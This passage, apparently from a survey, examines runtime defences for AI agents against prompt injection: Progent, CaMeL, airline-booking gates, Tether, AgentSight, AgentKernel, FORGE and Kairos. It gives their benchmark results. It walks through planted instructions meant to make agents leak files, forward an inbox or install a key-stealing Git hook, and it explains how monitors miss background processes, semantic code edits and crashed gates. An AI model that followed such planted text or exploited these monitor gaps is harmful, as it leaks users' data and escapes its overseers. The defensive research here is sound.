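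The checker runs where the harness or gateway issues tool calls, and it records each call it accepts, with fingerprints of the outputs. A new call may use only resources that the grant covers or that an accepted call produced, and it may not go beyond the actions and purposes still permitted at that point. The checker takes these facts from what it observes and from the tools' registered descriptions, never from the agent's explanation. Here it blocks the email search, so the agent never gets the information that prompted the message.

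Zhang and colleagues tested this on 1,248 constructed workflows, of which 1,008 contained a step that the checker should block. The checker missed none, while a simpler one that combined a list of allowed tools with a history of resources missed 509. They had derived the correct answers from the same rules that the checker enforces, so the perfect score shows mainly that the software implements its specification. A fairer test used 300 plans from a language model that had no information about the checker. The checker blocked 207 of the 223 forbidden steps it reached, or 93%, compared with 69% for the simpler checker, and neither blocked a permitted step. That test included only steps whose correct answer was clear from the tool calls, which are probably the easier ones.

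The prototype also refuses any step that draws on the results of two different earlier calls, which would rule out comparing a calendar with a project plan. More fundamentally, it can't check anything without a grant, and it doesn't derive one from the user's words. For "cancel my job", a trusted component would first have to write a grant that names the right job.

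## Can the user's request be turned into rules beforehand?

The user's own message is the most obvious source for a grant that names the right job. "Cancel my job" arrives before the agent has read any log, email or web page, so an attacker who plants text in those places cannot yet have influenced anything. A trusted component can then read the request, work out which actions it requires and write them as rules. Ordinary code applies the rules to every later call, and planted text cannot change them, though it may still mislead the agent.

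Progent and CaMeL are two well-developed designs that turn the user's request into rules beforehand. Progent produces a list of permitted tool calls, and CaMeL produces a complete program.

### Progent: a list of permitted calls

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) puts a checker between the agent and its tools. Each rule in a policy names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on its arguments, such as a particular recipient or a maximum amount. The checker applies "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and blocks any call that matches neither. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools. The model can propose changes to the policy as the agent finds out more, but it doesn't decide on individual calls.

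In their main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email titled "TODOs for the week".

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes new rules for reading email, looking up Slack details and posting to Slack.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the posting rule to that recipient.
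4. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending email, so the checker blocks the call, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

The new rules in step 2 are the risky part, because the email that prompts them could have come from an attacker. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy *P*′ with the current policy *P*, using a solver that can settle such logical questions exactly. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows, a change takes effect automatically only when

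*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Any other change is an expansion and needs approval, so the agent's permissions can't grow without it, even if planted text has manipulated the model that proposes the changes.

The operator can have a person approve policy expansions, set rules for them, or accept them all automatically. Accepting them all removes the protection, because a planted instruction may persuade the model to propose a looser policy, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out. The solver also checks only whether a new policy is narrower, not whether it is correct, so if the model narrowed a rule to the wrong job, the change would pass.

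On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, the first policy alone reduced attack success from 39.9% to 2.5%. Updating the policy and accepting every expansion reduced it to 1.0%, and having a security-conscious human review the expansions reduced it to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few to review. But Shi and colleagues had allowed harmless read-only tools from the start, and most AgentDojo requests make it clear what the agent will need.

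### CaMeL: a program written in advance

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, settles more before the agent starts. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) describes how it divides the work. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted content. An interpreter runs the program, makes the tool calls, and labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each call, a policy function checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

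One short program reads the messages in a chat channel, uses the quarantined model to find Bob's address in them, and sends "Meeting at 3pm" to that address. If a message in the channel contains an instruction to delete files, the files aren't deleted, because the program has no step for deleting files and the model that wrote the program never reads the channel. But a planted message could give a false address for Bob, and the program would then send the text to the wrong person.

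A policy function can prevent this by refusing any recipient that came from an untrusted source, but it would also refuse Bob's real address, since the label records where an address came from and not whether it is correct. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example of a more permissive rule, which accepts a recipient taken from an email if the subject and body of the outgoing message are trusted. An attacker could still divert the message, but could not use it to obtain text from an untrusted source.

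Refusals can also reveal information. Dongol proves that an attacker who sees the arguments of refused calls can learn about the user's private notes if the quarantined model's answers depend on them. Showing only which tool the monitor refused is harmless.

Writing the program first also lets a checker examine all of it before anything runs. Nikolaou and colleagues convert the program into a model of its possible runs and test that model against rules such as "every ticket that is opened must eventually be closed". Schneider's theorem implies that a monitor that sees one step at a time cannot enforce this kind of rule. If a program fails, the checker returns a run that breaks the rule, which the privileged model can use to repair the program. The checker may reject some safe programs because it simplifies loops. Passing the check shows that the program includes the closing step, but the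 tool that closes the ticket may still fail when the program calls it.

These guarantees require tradeoffs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) notes that CaMeL's programs cannot define their own functions or use recursion, and that they need a special interpreter. CaMeL's developers report that it uses nearly three times as many tokens as an ordinary agent.

### "Cancel my job" as a policy

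Suppose a user, Maria, asks an agent to cancel her job, and the cluster has one tool that lists jobs and another that cancels them. A policy in Progent's style might look like this.

| Rule | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Allow `list_jobs` when `owner` is `maria` | Which of her jobs she means |
| Allow `cancel_job` with any `id` | Whose job it is, how many jobs the agent may cancel, and whether unsaved results would be lost |
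| Block everything else | Steps that turn out to be necessary, such as saving the results first |

The policy is still useful because it stops a planted instruction from making the agent send email or start new jobs. But the policy would let the agent cancel every job on the cluster that its credentials allow it to.

A stricter policy would withhold the cancelling tool until the list came back. Suppose the list shows that Maria has two jobs, abc123 and abc124. Allowing the model to cancel abc123 would then expand its permissions, and whoever approves the change has to know which job she meant. If the policy had allowed any identifier from the start, the model could narrow the rule to abc123 without approval, even though it had only guessed that she meant that job.

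A CaMeL program would list Maria's jobs, ask the quarantined model to choose the best match, and cancel only that one. Making a single cancellation is an improvement, but the quarantined model would still be guessing. The policy function would give the same result whichever job the model chose. It would allow the cancellation if it treated the job list as trusted, and block it if it treated the list as untrusted, perhaps because other people can write job names.

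### Security and utility on AgentDojo

Hempel and colleagues ran both designs on AgentDojo while evaluating their own monitor. GPT-4.1 was the agent, and nobody was available to approve blocked actions.

| Defence | Attack success | User tasks completed under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 59.8% | 82.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 57.6% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 40.7% | 38.0% |

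CaMeL let through roughly one attack in 629 but completed fewer than half as many benign tasks as the undefended agent. Attacks had little effect on how many tasks it completed, as expected when planted text cannot alter the plan. Progent kept most of the agent's usefulness but let through about a quarter of the attacks that succeeded without a defence.

Each configuration ran only once, so small differences mean little. The large differences also appeared with Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B as the agent, where benign utility was 40.4% with CaMeL and 82.1% with Progent. With Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which completed only 29.8% of tasks without a defence, CaMeL barely reduced utility.

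Progent's 11.5% is much worse than the 1.0% its developers reported. The two tests used different agent models and different software, and Shi and colleagues excluded two of the attacker's goals as unrealistic, so both figures depend on the test conditions as well as the design. Progent also reduced successful attacks when the attacker used a language model to rewrite each injection over six rounds. In that test, which used GPT-4o mini, 7.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defence.

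### Needs that emerge during a task

AgentDojo suits these designs because the steps of a task are usually clear from the user's request. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill in a named file, the agent has to read the file and send the money. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks required the agent to change its plan along the way. They built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require such changes. These tasks take about seven steps on average, compared with three or four in AgentDojo, and each includes at least one legitimate instruction that the agent discovers while working.

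With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent completed 5.8% of these tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% for the undefended agent. It completed only 6.7% (four of the 60 tasks) without attacks, so attacks were not the main cause of the low rate. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it did somewhat better, completing 16.1% under attack and 25.0% without. CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the 12 models tested.

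In one of the tasks, a bank accepts a payment of more than $500 only after the agent enters a one-time password that the bank has just emailed to the user. Someone writing a policy for "pay this invoice" would have no reason to let the agent read the inbox. The agent learns that it needs to read the inbox only when the bank replies, and it then has to follow an instruction that wasn't in the user's request.

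Legitimate instructions can also closely resemble attacks. In another task, a friend emails the user to ask for a new light bulb and includes the username and password of the account to charge. An attacker who wanted the agent to make purchases could write much the same message. Progent's solver would detect that shopping required a new permission, but it could not determine whether the user wanted to help the friend.

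CaMeL's score of zero follows from its design. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that a planner cannot plan the steps of a task if they are written in untrusted content that it must not read. A program can include branches and loops for foreseeable variations, but the actions in each branch must be specified from the start. *AgenticOS*, an operating system design by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), would face the same difficulty, because an agent has to declare its needs before it starts and has no interface for anything it left out.

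Progent can revise its policy but still scored low, which Li and colleagues attribute to errors that build up. With around 33 tools available, the model often assigned the wrong permissions, and over a long task these mistakes blocked almost every useful tool. DRIFT also makes a plan first, but it has a separate validator that can accept departures from the plan. With GPT-4o, it completed 27.1% of tasks under attack, much better than Progent but half the undefended rate.

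The benchmark consists entirely of tasks that suit these defences badly, and agents were instructed never to ask the user for confirmation. Many of the tasks that failed under Progent might have succeeded if a person had been able to approve sensible expansions of the agent's permissions. The results therefore don't predict how either design would do on an ordinary mix of work, where many requests may be as predictable as paying a bill.

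### When a policy agrees with a request

Even if a request reveals everything the agent will need, somebody still has to translate it correctly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes mutual entailment as the test of a correct translation. A plain-language request *N* and a formal policy *P* agree if, for every state *s* that the system can reach and every action *a*,

*N* permits *a* in *s* ⇔ *P* permits *a* in *s*.

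A policy can permit something the request does not, which is a miss, or block something the request permits, which is a false block. The policy for Maria's request does both, since it lets the agent cancel a colleague's job and stops it from saving her results first.

No program can check this condition directly, because *N* is in ordinary language and often has more than one reading. A language model could compare the two, but its answer would only probably be correct. That is a serious limitation, because the formal policy was meant to avoid relying on a model's judgement.

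Words such as "sensitive" are hard to turn into rules because a policy can only refer to things that the system records. A salary figure is confidential in an email to a customer but routine in one to the payroll department. To enforce "do not share sensitive data", an administrator has to replace the word with something checkable, such as a list of folders or a pattern that matches account numbers. A checker that enforces this definition perfectly still misses a plan for redundancies saved in an ordinary folder. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls connecting such words to recorded facts "grounding" and describes it as an open problem. "My job" is easier to ground because the cluster records who owns each job, but Maria owns two, and the ownership record doesn't show which one she meant.

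A restricted vocabulary makes translation easier to check. Nikolaou and colleagues have a model express the user's request as requirements from a fixed list of types, for example that the program must perform a certain action. Ordinary code then rejects any requirement that is malformed or refers to a tool that doesn't exist, but it can't catch a well-formed requirement that the user never intended. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that a translator should also come with a limit on how far its policy can depart from the request, but no existing method provides such a limit.

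### Rules that need no knowledge of intent

Some rules avoid the translation problem because they apply regardless of what the user wants. For example, an airline may refuse to cancel certain tickets, and its booking database contains the facts needed to apply that rule. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested checks of this kind on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. The agent has the airline's rules in its instructions, but the booking tools carry out any well-formed call, even one that breaks them. In 78% of the observed failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error.

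They placed small programs called gates in front of the tools that change bookings. A gate is a fixed function

*g*(tool, arguments, database state) → allow or reject.

The enforcement layer reads the database but never writes to it or calls a language model. One of its gates blocks cancellations that are ineligible because of the fare, timing, insurance or flights already taken. Others check baggage changes, prevent changes to the number of passengers, and block changes to records that the agent has not read. When a gate rejects a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

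With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the four gates raised task success from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs showed nearly the same gain. Most of the gain came from the 26 of 50 tasks in which a gate blocked something. Enforcement usually reduces utility, but here a forbidden change would often have made the task fail anyway, so blocking it gave the agent another chance. GPT-5.2 also attempted forbidden changes, and its success rose from 61.2% to 71.6% with the gates, though that test was smaller and has not been repeated.

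A fixed rule can be consistently wrong, and the gates varied greatly in quality. All 161 calls that the cancellation gate blocked were real violations, but only two of the 42 that the baggage gate blocked were. In tests that removed one gate at a time, only removing the cancellation gate lowered task success.

The cancellation gate helped most when a customer lied. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the rules forbid. Agents with the gate handled this correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without it did so in at most one of 16. A policy derived from the customer's request would not have helped, because the request contained the false information. The gate worked because it used the airline's own records.

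Gates add little where tools already enforce the rules, as in the benchmark's retail section, where a set of gates brought no improvement. Blocking a forbidden call also doesn't guarantee that the agent will find a permitted one. In one airline task, the agent kept running into the same gate and failed every time. The prototype lets a call through if the gate crashes, which avoids false blocks in an experiment but would give an attacker a reason to crash the gate in an enforcement layer.

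On the cluster, a gate could check who owns a job before the agent cancels it. This would protect a colleague's jobs, but it would not stop the agent from cancelling the wrong one of Maria's. The check also requires the call to have a field for the job's identifier, which a shell script that cancels jobs may not provide.

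## Can a monitor work out what a command does and where its data came from?

Coding agents do much of their work through a shell, where the whole command may be `python cleanup.py`. This gives the script's name but doesn't show what the script does. It might delete old logs, cancel abc123 or send a file to another company, depending on its contents, the files on the disk and the replies from any server it contacts.

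A monitor could read a script before it runs, but scripts can assemble file names and addresses while running, so reading them often doesn't show what they will access. Short, familiar commands can also have effects that aren't visible in their text, such as the network lookup used in the Claude Code attack in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*. Running a command reveals what it does, but the damage may already be done by then.

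A monitor that checks each action separately can miss a leak even if it identifies every effect of each action. For example, an agent might copy a confidential file into a draft report and later upload the report.

### Running the command in a disposable copy

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a monitor that lets a command run but keeps its changes away from the real files. Researchers from Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities published the design in November 2026.

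1. It places a temporary layer over the computer's files. The command can read the real files, but all its changes go into the layer.
2. A tracer records the system calls that the command and its child processes make, such as opening or writing a file. A local proxy intercepts each outgoing network request and records its destination and, where possible, its contents.
3. A component called Isolate condenses this record, which can contain thousands of calls, into a short list of abstract actions, such as copying one file to another or uploading a file to an address.
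4. A policy monitor checks each abstract action and updates its security labels for the files involved.
5. If the policy permits every action, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards the layer.

A command may need the reply to a network request before it can continue, so the proxy can't always hold the request until the command ends. It therefore forwards or drops each request based on what the command has done so far.

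The third step involves some guesswork, because system calls can show that a process read one file and then wrote another, but not whether anything from the first file ended up in the second. Tether assumes that it did. Isolate reports a copy if the process read one file before writing, and a concatenation if it read several. Anything the process prints goes back to the agent, so Tether assumes that the agent has read every file the process read. These assumptions cause some false blocks, but they are meant to ensure that Tether never misses a flow between the files it tracks.

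### Labels that follow the data

Tether's record of earlier commands consists mainly of information-flow labels, which show how confidential and how trustworthy each piece of data is. In the published policy, confidentiality rises from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret, and integrity is either Trusted or Untrusted. The symbol ⊑ means "no more restricted than", and *x* ⊔ *y* is the least restrictive label that covers both *x* and *y*. For example, combining Public, Untrusted data with Secret, Trusted data gives Secret, Untrusted data.

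Let σ(*f*) be the label on the contents of a file or network address *f*, *T* the label on everything the agent has read so far, and loc(*d*) the label of the folder containing *d*. Each abstract action changes the labels by a fixed rule.

| Inferred action | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|
| Read file *f*, or receive data from address *f* | *T* becomes *T* ⊔ σ(*f*) |
| Write to file *f* from the agent's context | σ(*f*) becomes σ(*f*) ⊔ *T* |
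| Create file *f* | σ(*f*) becomes *T* |
| Copy *s* to *d*, or download *s* to *d* | σ(*d*) becomes σ(*s*) ⊔ loc(*d*) |
| Concatenate *s*₁ … *s*ₙ into *d* | σ(*d*) becomes σ(*s*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ σ(*s*ₙ) ⊔ loc(*d*) |
| Delete file *f* | σ(*f*) returns to the lowest label |
| Send data from the context, or upload a file | No change, but the policy checks the labels first |

Another action, gaining administrator rights, changes a separate record of the agent's privileges. Copying replaces the destination's label because it replaces the contents. Appending counts as concatenating the file's earlier contents with the new text, so adding public text to a sensitive file doesn't lower its label.

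In Sistla and colleagues' main example, a company's inventory, `data/servers.csv`, is labeled Sensitive and every other file is labeled Public. The agent may upload status reports to GitHub but must not send the inventory there. A simplified rule permits an upload of *f* only if σ(*f*) ⊑ Public.

| Step | Command | Report's label afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload `scratch/report.txt` to GitHub | Public | Allow |
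| 2 | Copy `data/servers.csv` over `scratch/report.txt` | Sensitive | Allow |
| 3 | Upload `scratch/report.txt` to GitHub | Sensitive | Refuse |

The first and third commands are identical, and Isolate infers the same abstract action from both. The decisions differ only because the copy changed the report's label. If the agent had first moved the inventory through several temporary files, the label would have followed it, and the same rule would have refused the upload. A status file copied from a public template would stay Public, and the agent could still upload it.

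Sistla and colleagues tried to write the same policy for existing tools. NVIDIA's OpenShell and Amazon's policy language Cedar judge each request separately, so a rule that allows the first upload also allows the third. Amazon's Dogwood adds a log of past events to Cedar, and a rule can search the log for a copy from the inventory to the report, by default within the last 24 hours. But the rule has to spell out every possible chain of copies. With *m* kinds of copying action, covering chains of up to *k* copies takes

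*m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ

patterns, which is already 120 for three kinds of action and chains of up to four. A single broad rule could refuse to upload any file written after a command has read the inventory, but it would also block the harmless status file.

### Watching actions that the monitor allows

Tether can block the third command only because it observed the second, which there was no reason to block. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) distinguishes mediation, in which the monitor observes and evaluates an action, from enforcement, in which it blocks, changes or reverses something. An enforcement layer has to do both, so "intervention" is a clearer word for the second.

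A monitor that watches only the actions it expects to intervene in misses the history it needs for later decisions. For instance, it can't enforce Schneider's ban on sending messages after reading a file if it didn't record the read. If the monitor relies on labels, missing a copy can also leave a file with the wrong label, which then passes to every file made from it.

Tallam wants a monitor at seven points, from when an agent forms a plan to when the system seals its audit record. The argument for this is structural. A prototype makes each decision in a few microseconds, but it covers only the core of the policy engine. Tallam leaves testing the full system with live agents to future work.

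Background processes are a problem for Tether because it needs to watch everything. Its tracer stops when the main command finishes, so a process that keeps running could copy files without updating their labels. Tether pauses such processes until the policy allows or blocks them, and a strict policy can block them all.

### Results on recorded coding work

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded agent runs from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest covers system administration in 88 Linux containers, and LinuxArena covers software engineering in 10 production environments. In benign runs the agent does only its assigned task, and in adversarial runs it also pursues a harmful side task. All the tasks shared one set of rules, with file labels and lists of permitted paths and hosts adjusted to each task's description.

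For comparison, they ran an open-source version of Claude Code's reviewing model, auto mode, on the same trajectories. The reviewer used Claude Sonnet 5, first with auto mode's default rules and then with Tether's policy and task settings given as text.

| Monitor | MonitoringBenchHonest: attacks blocked (of 199) | MonitoringBenchHonest: benign runs blocked (of 218) | LinuxArena: attacks blocked (of 145) | LinuxArena: benign runs blocked (of 1,372) |
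|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 (100%) | 5 (2.3%) | 145 (100%) | 69 (5.0%) |
| Auto mode, default rules | 173 (86.9%) | 77 (35.3%) | 142 (97.9%) | 78 (5.7%) |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 164 (82.4%) | 32 (14.7%) | 143 (98.6%) | 23 (1.7%) |

Neither configuration of auto mode detected attacks hidden inside scripts, which is expected because the reviewer is given only the command line. On LinuxArena, however, the configuration with Tether's policy missed only two attacks and blocked a third as many benign runs as Tether did.

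The comparison favours Tether because it includes only trajectories in which Tether could trace and interpret every action. Sistla and colleagues also refined the shared rules by running drafts of them on benchmark traces, so error rates on unfamiliar work may be higher. Tether can follow the inventory through any number of copies, but only after someone has labelled it as sensitive.

Of the 74 benign trajectories that Tether blocked, 50 involved unrequested edits to protected files, and seven contacted undeclared hosts. Sistla and colleagues consider those blocks correct under the policy and suggest that the monitor could prompt the user instead of blocking the action. The other 17 are harder to fix. A command that searches every file on the machine also opens the secret ones, and Tether then has to treat the agent as having read them.

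If one trajectory in a thousand were an attack, a monitor with Tether's overall false-block rate of 4.7% would block about 47 harmless ones for each attack it stopped.

### Beyond Tether's scope

Sistla and colleagues report only percentages for the trajectories that their main test left out. They class 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest trajectories and 22.1% of LinuxArena trajectories as purely semantic, meaning a monitor would have to understand the content to judge them. Another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involved background processes or databases, which Tether can detect but not follow in detail. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all the trajectories that could be replayed or only of those outside the main test. If they cover all replayable trajectories, the perfect score applies to only about 36% of the first benchmark and 6% of the second.

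A stricter policy can close the route through background processes and databases by blocking the operation or asking the user. But agents often have good reason to start a test server or query a database, and the paper doesn't report how often the stricter policy wrongly blocks operations.

A purely semantic attack breaks no rule about where data may go. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy up a login function, and the agent also weakens the password check. The agent edits the file it was supposed to edit, nothing confidential leaves the machine, and the labels are the same as after a harmless edit. Better tracing would not help, because the monitor already records exactly which bytes changed, and the harm lies in what the new code does. Sistla and colleagues suggest adding a language model to classify such edits, but any guarantee would then depend on the classifier being right.

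A script that cancels the wrong one of Maria's two jobs doesn't break any flow rule either, even if Tether can establish that the script's request specified abc123.

### What the proofs cover

Sistla and colleagues wrote their policy language inside Lean, a proof assistant, which let them prove seven properties of the benchmark policy. One is that if the agent starts without secret data, no sequence of permitted actions, however long, brings data labelled Secret into its context. But the proofs take the list of abstract actions as given, so if Isolate failed to report a copy, the data could leak even though the theorem would still be true.

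They therefore tested Isolate by generating random chains of file operations, carrying out each one through a randomly chosen system mechanism, and comparing the monitor's decisions with the correct ones. These tests, along with trials against an agent instructed to get past the monitor, revealed gaps in the tracing. After repairs, the agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions, on 10 tasks in a simple artificial environment. The result applies only to the kinds of action that Tether models. Its trusted computing base also includes the operating system kernel, the tracer and the network proxy, which together are much too large to meet Anderson's demand for a checker that people can verify completely.

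### Linking the conversation to system events

Tether establishes what a command did but not which part of the conversation led to it. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tries to recover that link from outside the agent's software. It uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, checked programs inside the kernel. One program reads the traffic between the agent and its language model at the encryption library, where the text is unencrypted. Another records system events such as starting a program, opening a file or connecting to a server.

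AgentSight matches the two records by means of three clues:

- **Ancestry:** the process that acted is a descendant of the agent's process.
- **Timing:** the event came shortly after a reply from the model, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Arguments:** a file name, address or command in the reply also appears in the system call.

Suppose the model replies with a command to cancel abc123, and 200 milliseconds later a child process starts with "abc123" among its arguments and connects to the cluster. The timing, the parent process and the matching argument all agree, so an investigator could trace the deletion back to the conversation. Such links are weaker than "definitive", the word Zheng and colleagues use for them, because two tasks running at once may produce similar events within the same half-second, and a script may act on a value that never appeared in the model's reply.

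After matching the records, AgentSight gives the trace to a second language model, which checks it for signs of trouble. In one case study, planted text led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events to 37, and the second model identified the sequence as a probable attack because it didn't fit the agent's stated goal. This was a single demonstration, with no measured error rates. The monitoring slowed three programming tasks by an average of 2.9%. AgentSight only observes, so the file had already been sent by the time the second model could raise an alarm.

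Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, propose a design that intervenes while the command is running. Before a tool starts, fixed rules, and in doubtful cases a language model, judge whether the action fits the user's goal. AgentKernel then turns that judgement into a list of the files, network addresses and address lookups that the tool may use:

Allow(*t*) = *E*(*t*, *S*, *M*, labels),

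where *t* is the tool call, *S* is the most the agent may ever do, *M* is the tool's own declaration of what it needs, and *E* is the evaluation. Programs in the kernel apply the list to the tool and to every process it starts. If a process goes beyond the list, AgentKernel pauses it.

AgentKernel limits a command's effects in advance, so unlike Tether, it doesn't have to discover them before it decides. For "cancel my job", the list might contain the cluster's address and the files that the cancellation tool needs. A script that also tried to read Maria's private keys would fail, whatever its text looked like. But the list can't be more precise than the events the kernel handles, and the connection that cancels abc123 can also cancel every other job that the agent's credentials cover. If the model misjudges what Maria wants, the kernel will enforce the mistake. And if AgentKernel stops a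 command halfway through, the changes the command has already made may remain, whereas Tether would discard its file changes. Zou and colleagues support the design with a security argument but don't measure how often the lists would be too wide or too narrow.

### Label explosion

Labels that follow data tend to spread until they cover almost everything, a problem known as label explosion. With Tether, an agent can copy the inventory without raising *T*, because the contents never enter its context. But if the agent runs a local check on the inventory that prints only "passed", Tether treats that word as derived from the inventory and raises *T* to Sensitive. The full version of the upload rule tests *T* ⊔ σ(*f*), and no update rule ever lowers *T*, so Tether blocks every later upload to GitHub, even of a file that was always public.

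Language models make data harder to trace. When an ordinary program combines two files, a monitor can sometimes follow which bytes went where, but it can't tell which parts of its context a model used to write a reply. A cautious monitor must therefore assume that the model used all of it, so if the model reads a single web page early in a session, the monitor has to treat every later action as untrusted.

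The usual remedy is declassification, a trusted rule that lowers a label once certain conditions hold, for example after a program has removed every confidential figure from a report. Tether's published policy has no such rule, although Sistla and colleagues say it would be easy to add. Deciding when the output is safe is harder, and labels were supposed to make that sort of judgement unnecessary.

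Zou and colleagues try to limit how far restrictive labels spread in an agent's long-term memory. In their example, a session contains a user's preference (trusted and public), a private email (trusted and secret) and an extract from a web page (untrusted and public). A single label for the session would have to be untrusted and secret, which would make most of its memories unusable. AgentKernel divides the session into segments, works out which segments support each memory, and looks for the least restrictive label that still accounts for that memory. The stored preference can then stay trusted and public.

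This makes the memories more useful but gives up some security. An attacker who can blur the boundary between trusted and untrusted segments may cause a memory to get a label that is too permissive. A session-wide label can't fail in that way. Zou and colleagues accept the risk because the kernel still limits which operations are permitted, but that limit doesn't stop a false memory from leading to a permitted action.

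### Rules over a graph of causes

Another way to limit the damage is to keep the full history and have each rule specify which parts of it matter. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called FORGE that does this. It records messages, tool calls and tool results as points in a graph, with an arrow from each event to any later event it may have influenced. When several agents work at the same time, the graph distinguishes events that could have affected the action from those that merely came earlier in the log.

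Policies are rules in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. A rule against leaks could read:

- An event is tainted if it is untrusted input, or if it depends on a tainted event.
- An event carries a secret if it is sensitive input, or if it depends on an event that carries a secret.
- Deny an action if it sends data outside, is tainted and carries a secret.

The first two rules refer to themselves, so they cover dependency chains of any length. If an agent reads a vendor's document containing planted instructions, then reads an internal file and tries to email an outsider, the email depends on both documents and FORGE blocks it. Basic Datalog rules like these always produce an answer on a finite record. The median decision took under a millisecond in tests with 32 agents running at once.

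The same graph can show whether a required step happened. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a team of agents that consult drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration. Each agent instance needed a supervisor's approval before it could read the labels. When the rule was only in their prompts, the agents made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 trials. With FORGE, no unauthorised request got through. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions, but FORGE increased the average trial time from 59 to 67 seconds.

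A graph doesn't prevent label explosion by itself, because FORGE also treats each model reply as dependent on every message in its history. The difference comes from the policy rules. Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent. The first, taken from an earlier system, FIDES, uses flow labels and blocks any consequential call once untrusted content has entered the context. The second uses provenance and checks whether the user requested the action's effect and whether the particular recipient or target came from an acceptable source. Every configuration in the table also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, a simple defence built into the benchmark.

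| Policy | Benign utility | User tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Flow labels | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| Provenance of each action | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The figures are averages over five rounds on the 949-case version of the benchmark. The two policies were about equally secure, but the provenance rules preserved nearly twice as much useful work. Benign utility under those rules was still about 21 percentage points lower than with no policy. Palumbo and colleagues had to write the rules in advance, and FORGE doesn't derive new ones from an unfamiliar request.

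FORGE records events by wrapping functions in the agent's framework and in common web libraries, so it misses anything that doesn't go through those functions. A shell command appears in its graph as one call and one result. If that command copied the inventory into a report, the graph would show only the command's text and output. Tether's labels would record the copy but not the conversation before it. Combining the two would require reliably matching each tool call to the system calls it caused, which AgentSight's clues don't yet allow.

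## Can the decision wait until there is more evidence?

Tether decides when a command finishes, but the command's purpose may still be unclear at that point. Suppose Alice asks a coding agent to set up a repository, and a guide on the web tells the agent to install a pre-commit hook, a script that the version-control program Git runs automatically before it saves changes. Many projects use hooks to check formatting, but a hook can also send Alice's private key to a stranger. In both cases, the agent writes a script from a web page into the repository, and the script's text may not show what it will do.

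A monitor that has to rule on the write immediately can refuse it, which breaks ordinary setups, or allow it, which leaves the hook in the repository even if the monitor later stops the theft. Hempel and colleagues designed their monitor, Kairos, to hold the write instead. The agent carries on as if the hook were installed. When the agent saves its changes, the hook runs and tries to send the key, which the policy forbids. Kairos then has evidence of what the hook was for and discards the hook.

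The idea of running a program first and judging it later is older than AI agents. *TxBox* (Jana, Porter and Shmatikov, 2011) gives the example of a downloaded video codec that is allowed to write only to the user's video folder. The codec corrupts the videos and then tries to connect to the network. An ordinary sandbox blocks the connection and stops the program, but the videos are already damaged. TxBox ran the program inside a transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all, so it could undo the earlier changes when the program tried a forbidden connection.

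### Release, refuse or defer

Kairos runs the agent in a small virtual machine and checks what crosses the edge. A tool call, a shell command and a script all reach the monitor as the same file operations and network requests. For each outgoing effect *e*, the monitor considers the whole trace σ of what has crossed so far and makes one of three decisions:

δ(σ, *e*) =
- refuse, if one of the operator's rules forbids *e*;
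- release, if the policy can vouch for *e*;
- defer, in every other case.

An effect satisfies the policy if the values that control it, such as its destination or the command it runs, come from a trusted source and its destination is cleared to receive the data. Its other contents are allowed to be untrusted because a summary of an email, for example, has to contain some of the email's text.

How the monitor holds an effect depends on what the agent needs in the meantime.

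| Effect | What the monitor does | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| A change to a file in the working directory | Stages the change in a layer over the real files | The changed file |
| A request that changes something elsewhere and returns only a confirmation | Stalls the request at a network proxy | A stand-in reply, called a stub |
| A request whose reply the agent needs, such as fetching a page | Decides before the request goes out | Nothing until the decision |

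Because it can hold effects and release them later, Kairos is an edit automaton.

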